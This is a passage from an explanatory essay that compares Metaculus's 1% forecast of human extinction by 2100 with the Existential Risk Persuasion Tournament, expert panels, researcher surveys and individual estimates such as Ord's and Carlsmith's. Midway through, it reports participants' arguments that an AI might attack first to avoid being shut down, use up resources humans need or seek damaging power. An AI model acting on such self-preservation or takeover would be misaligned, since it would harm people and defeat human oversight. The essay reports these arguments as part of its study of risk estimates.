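Disagreement among forecasters also affects the multiplication. Suppose half of them put each of four steps at 10% and the other half put each at 50%. Each step then averages 30%, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.8%. But the first group gives extinction a 0.01% chance and the second gives it 6.25%, for an average of 3.1%. People who expect a catastrophe are probably also more likely to blame AI and to expect few survivors, so multiplying the published figures may understate what the average forecaster believes.

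Published medians can also be inconsistent with each other even when each forecaster's own answers are consistent. If three forecasters each see a 9% chance of extinction and each attributes all of it to a different cause, the median is zero for each cause but 9% for extinction from any cause.

If the same people answer both questions consistently, and their forecasts carry the same weights in each, the median for extinction from AI can't be higher than the median for extinction from all causes. When it is higher on Metaculus, either the two questions have different forecasters or weights, or some people have contradicted themselves.

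### Contradictions and misunderstandings

The clearest contradiction is within the Ragnarök series. In an undated set of readings, the probabilities of each cause, given a global catastrophe, were 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 21% for other risks, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 105% even without engineered pathogens, so they can't all be right unless one catastrophe can count under two causes.

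The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that different people forecast each question. About 1,700 people have forecast question 578, but only 44 have forecast the chance of extinction after a collapse, and the eight who forecast most recently carry half the weight. The figure for that smaller question was 29% in one reading and 22% in another, with the same number of forecasters. Tamay suggested that people who worry most about catastrophes are also more likely to forecast them and keep their forecasts up to date. That could raise the figures on obscure questions more than on a famous one like question 578.

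Old forecasts matter less, but forecasts from different years can seem to contradict each other even if the forecasts on any one day were consistent. Incentives may explain another part of the gap, since most forecasters would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity and could still receive their scores, which they couldn't do after extinction.

Some apparent contradictions come from misreading a condition. Question 17735 is about the chance of extinction before 2100 if another event happens. The Manifold commenter said that it had the same resolution criteria as question 578 but a higher forecast, and cited this as evidence that Metaculus's forecasts were incompatible. But a condition that makes extinction more likely should raise the forecast. The two forecasts contradict each other only if the conditional one is higher than the probability of extinction divided by the probability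 of the assumed event. With question 578 at 1% and a 25% chance of the assumed event, that limit is 4%.

The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a similar pair of answers. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, while their median for extinction was 1% assuming AGI arrives by 2070. By the same rule, and ignoring a small difference in wording, those answers are consistent if the probability of AGI by 2070 is no more than about 22%.

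Dickens's comparison of question 578 with forecasts of existential risk from AGI has a similar problem. Those forecasts ranged from 9.3% to 50%, depending on when AGI arrives, and Dickens called them "definitely not consistent" with question 578. But existential risk is broader than extinction. If AGI is certain to arrive this century and the existential risk from it is 9.3%, a 1% chance of extinction means that about one in nine existential catastrophes from AGI would kill everyone. Many people who worry about AI would find that share implausibly low, but it doesn't make the forecasts mathematically inconsistent.

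## How the 1% compares with tournaments, surveys and individual estimates

Other estimates of the danger to humanity range from less than one in a million to 25%, though many of them use a different outcome or deadline from question 578. The table compares Metaculus's forecast with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2026 panel of AI experts run by the institute that ran the XPT, two conference polls, a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). All the group figures are medians.

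| Source | Date | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question 578 | November 2025 | About 1,700 users | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| XPT | October 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left, any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| XPT | October 2022 | Experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left, any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| XPT | October 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left, because of AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
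| XPT | October 2022 | AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left, because of AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Oxford conference | 2008 | Attendees | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 19% |
| Existential risk conference | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
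| AI Impacts | October 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, because of AI | None | 5% |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | One person | Existential catastrophe, any cause | 2120 | 1 in 6 |

Only the Oxford poll and the first two XPT rows cover nearly the same event as question 578.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also says that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so 80 is too low.

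The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at what the others had written. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. Team members voted on whose explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for outcomes after 2030.

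These were the final medians for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, because of AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction because of AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction because of nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
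| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed almost exactly on the risk from natural causes, where the geological record gives some idea of how often disasters happen. Karger took this as a sign that the experts weren't simply prone to giving high numbers for everything.

Metaculus's users agree with the superforecasters on extinction but not on lesser disasters. In late 2025, they put the chance of a global catastrophe at 35%, far above either XPT group. Taken at face value, the Metaculus medians imply that about one catastrophe in 35 ends in extinction, compared with one in nine for the superforecasters and nearly one in three for the experts.

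As on Metaculus, individual forecasts varied enormously around the medians. Excluding a few answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of XPT forecasts for extinction from any cause ranged from about 0.001% to 49%.

### The case for low and high estimates

Both groups expected major advances in AI. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The groups differed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

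Perhaps the most common argument for a low figure was that killing nearly everyone is extremely difficult. In the team summaries that Hadshar collected, one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about 10,000 members, twice the number needed to avoid extinction under the tournament's rules. Another team compared people in remote places to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to hunt them down because they would pose no threat to it. Sceptics also expected people to fight back and governments to keep AI away from critical systems.

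The more worried participants replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down. They said it could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or some technology that doesn't exist yet, and might need to succeed only once. They expected people to hand over critical systems because AI would run them much more efficiently. They also thought AI could kill people without targeting them, by using up resources that humans need or by cooling the planet for its own purposes.

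The argument that remote tribes would survive is strong for nuclear war, since nobody would have a reason to bomb Papua New Guinea. It's weaker for an AI that could make the whole planet uninhabitable, because nobody would have to find the tribes to kill them. How much it should lower estimates of extinction risk from AI depends on how powerful AI can become. The argument is even stronger for question 578 than for the XPT, because a single survivor is enough for a "no". But it gives little reason to worry less about catastrophes that leave some people alive.

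In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement about AI more closely with 11 worried people and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with the worried group putting the chance at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

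The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. Someone who gives a low forecast for 2100 may therefore still think AI is very dangerous in the long run. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

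### Why neither side moved the other

In the first stage of the XPT, before any discussion, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

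Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalled experts who cited Ord's book and superforecasters who answered that Ord was just "one random philosopher". In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants described slow written exchanges with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question in the meantime. About half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

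Better conditions for debate made little difference, though. The 2023 project lasted eight weeks and included video calls, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because the risk of being proved wrong was so remote. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The contrast between near-term and distant forecasts fits this explanation, but it would also appear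 if those people sincerely expected AI progress to accelerate. As Karger said in the interview, an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line early on.

### Percentages and odds

The organisers also questioned several hundred members of the public, whose median answers were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. They then surveyed the same people again, showing them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asking for odds instead of percentages. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, both more than half a million times lower.

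It isn't clear whether the odds or the examples caused the drop. In a later trial, the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

The new answers aren't obviously better than the old ones. Superforecasters and experts both put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's revised figure for all causes. But percentages also seem to mislead people. Karger cited Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

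Metaculus users also answer in percentages, so the format may have raised the 1% forecast on question 578. Experienced forecasters are probably less suggestible than the general public, but as of September 2024 the researchers hadn't tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. Four of them were about AI: three on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one on the year an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, superforecasters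 had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than someone who assumed nothing would change.

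People who did well on these questions were as worried about extinction as people who did badly, so the results don't show whether 1% or 6% is the better forecast. They do weaken one argument for a low figure, that AI progress would soon slow down. But even when the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median was only 1%, so faster progress alone wouldn't have brought them up to the AI experts' 3%.

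Participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates. Among the best fifth, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the expert figure is based on only five people. Hadshar warns that superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, and that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts.

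### The 2026 expert panel

Forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

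The next round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

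| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Their 10% for AI is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT, despite four years of faster progress than most people had expected. The choice of experts may explain the difference, as about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

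The panel's figures don't cover extinction, but forecasts from the XPT allow a rough conversion. Its superforecasters thought that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and its AI experts thought 25%. Multiplying the panel's 2% by the lower share and its 10% by the higher one gives a range of 0.4% to 2.5% for the chance of extinction from AI. Question 578's 1% for all causes is toward the lower end of that range.

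Other surveys use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. The survey counted a result as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths (about one eight-hundredth of the panel's threshold), $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

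### Surveys of researchers and conference-goers

The 2008 Oxford poll is worded most like question 578, but its 19% estimate comes from a self-selected group. Respondents also don't seem to have thought very hard about the differences between outcomes, since their median estimate was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it killing everyone.

A more recent poll, taken in February 2026 at a meeting for people who work on existential risk, has the same problem. Its 59 respondents gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, but the question also counted permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future.

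Self-selection can also keep sceptics out of a forecasting tournament. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. The superforecasters who did join may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by inviting everyone who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Korzekwa and colleagues report that 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023 and that most groups responded at similar rates. Half of those asked gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the 5% isn't a forecast of extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes this wording and criticises the survey for framing the question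 this way. The question also had no deadline, so a disaster in 2300 would count.

Another version asked researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome in 2022 was also 5%. This format discourages tiny probabilities, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to enter 0.0001% and choose four other numbers that bring the total to 100%.

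Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the 2023 survey. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The results of a 2024 wave were still unpublished in March 2026.

### Individual estimates

People who work on AI often give a "P(doom)", an informal name for their probability of a disastrous outcome from AI. Many of these figures don't define the outcome or give a date. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts surveys, puts extinction at 19%. That figure has no deadline, so it can't be compared with a forecast for 2100.

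Toby Ord's estimate of one in six covers any existential catastrophe by 2120. He puts the risk from AI at 10%, from engineered pandemics at 3.3% and from nuclear war at 0.1%. Because the estimate includes catastrophes that leave people alive and runs 20 years longer than Metaculus's question, it is only an upper limit on his probability for that question. It would be consistent with Metaculus's 1% if the risk of extinction before 2100 made up about 6% of the total.

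The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI step by step. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to use them. Carlsmith then gave a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than superficially attractive but dangerous ones, and a 65% chance that some of these systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, for instance over $1 trillion. Multiplied together, these give about a 14% chance of such damage. Carlsmith originally put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, which implies that a little over a third of those cases would go that far, and later raised it to more than 10%.

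In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad used Carlsmith's model to put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. That is 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's original 5%. Both estimates cover only AI and end 30 years before question 578 does.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has declined to give a number, but has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. The XPT's figure for extinction by 2100 from all natural causes, including asteroids, was about 0.004%, so anyone who accepts both that figure and LeCun's comparison should put extinction from AI below 0.004%. They could still enter 1% on question 578 if they thought nuclear war or a pandemic was likely enough to kill everyone, but the superforecasters and nuclear experts in the XPT both put extinction from nuclear war well below 1%.
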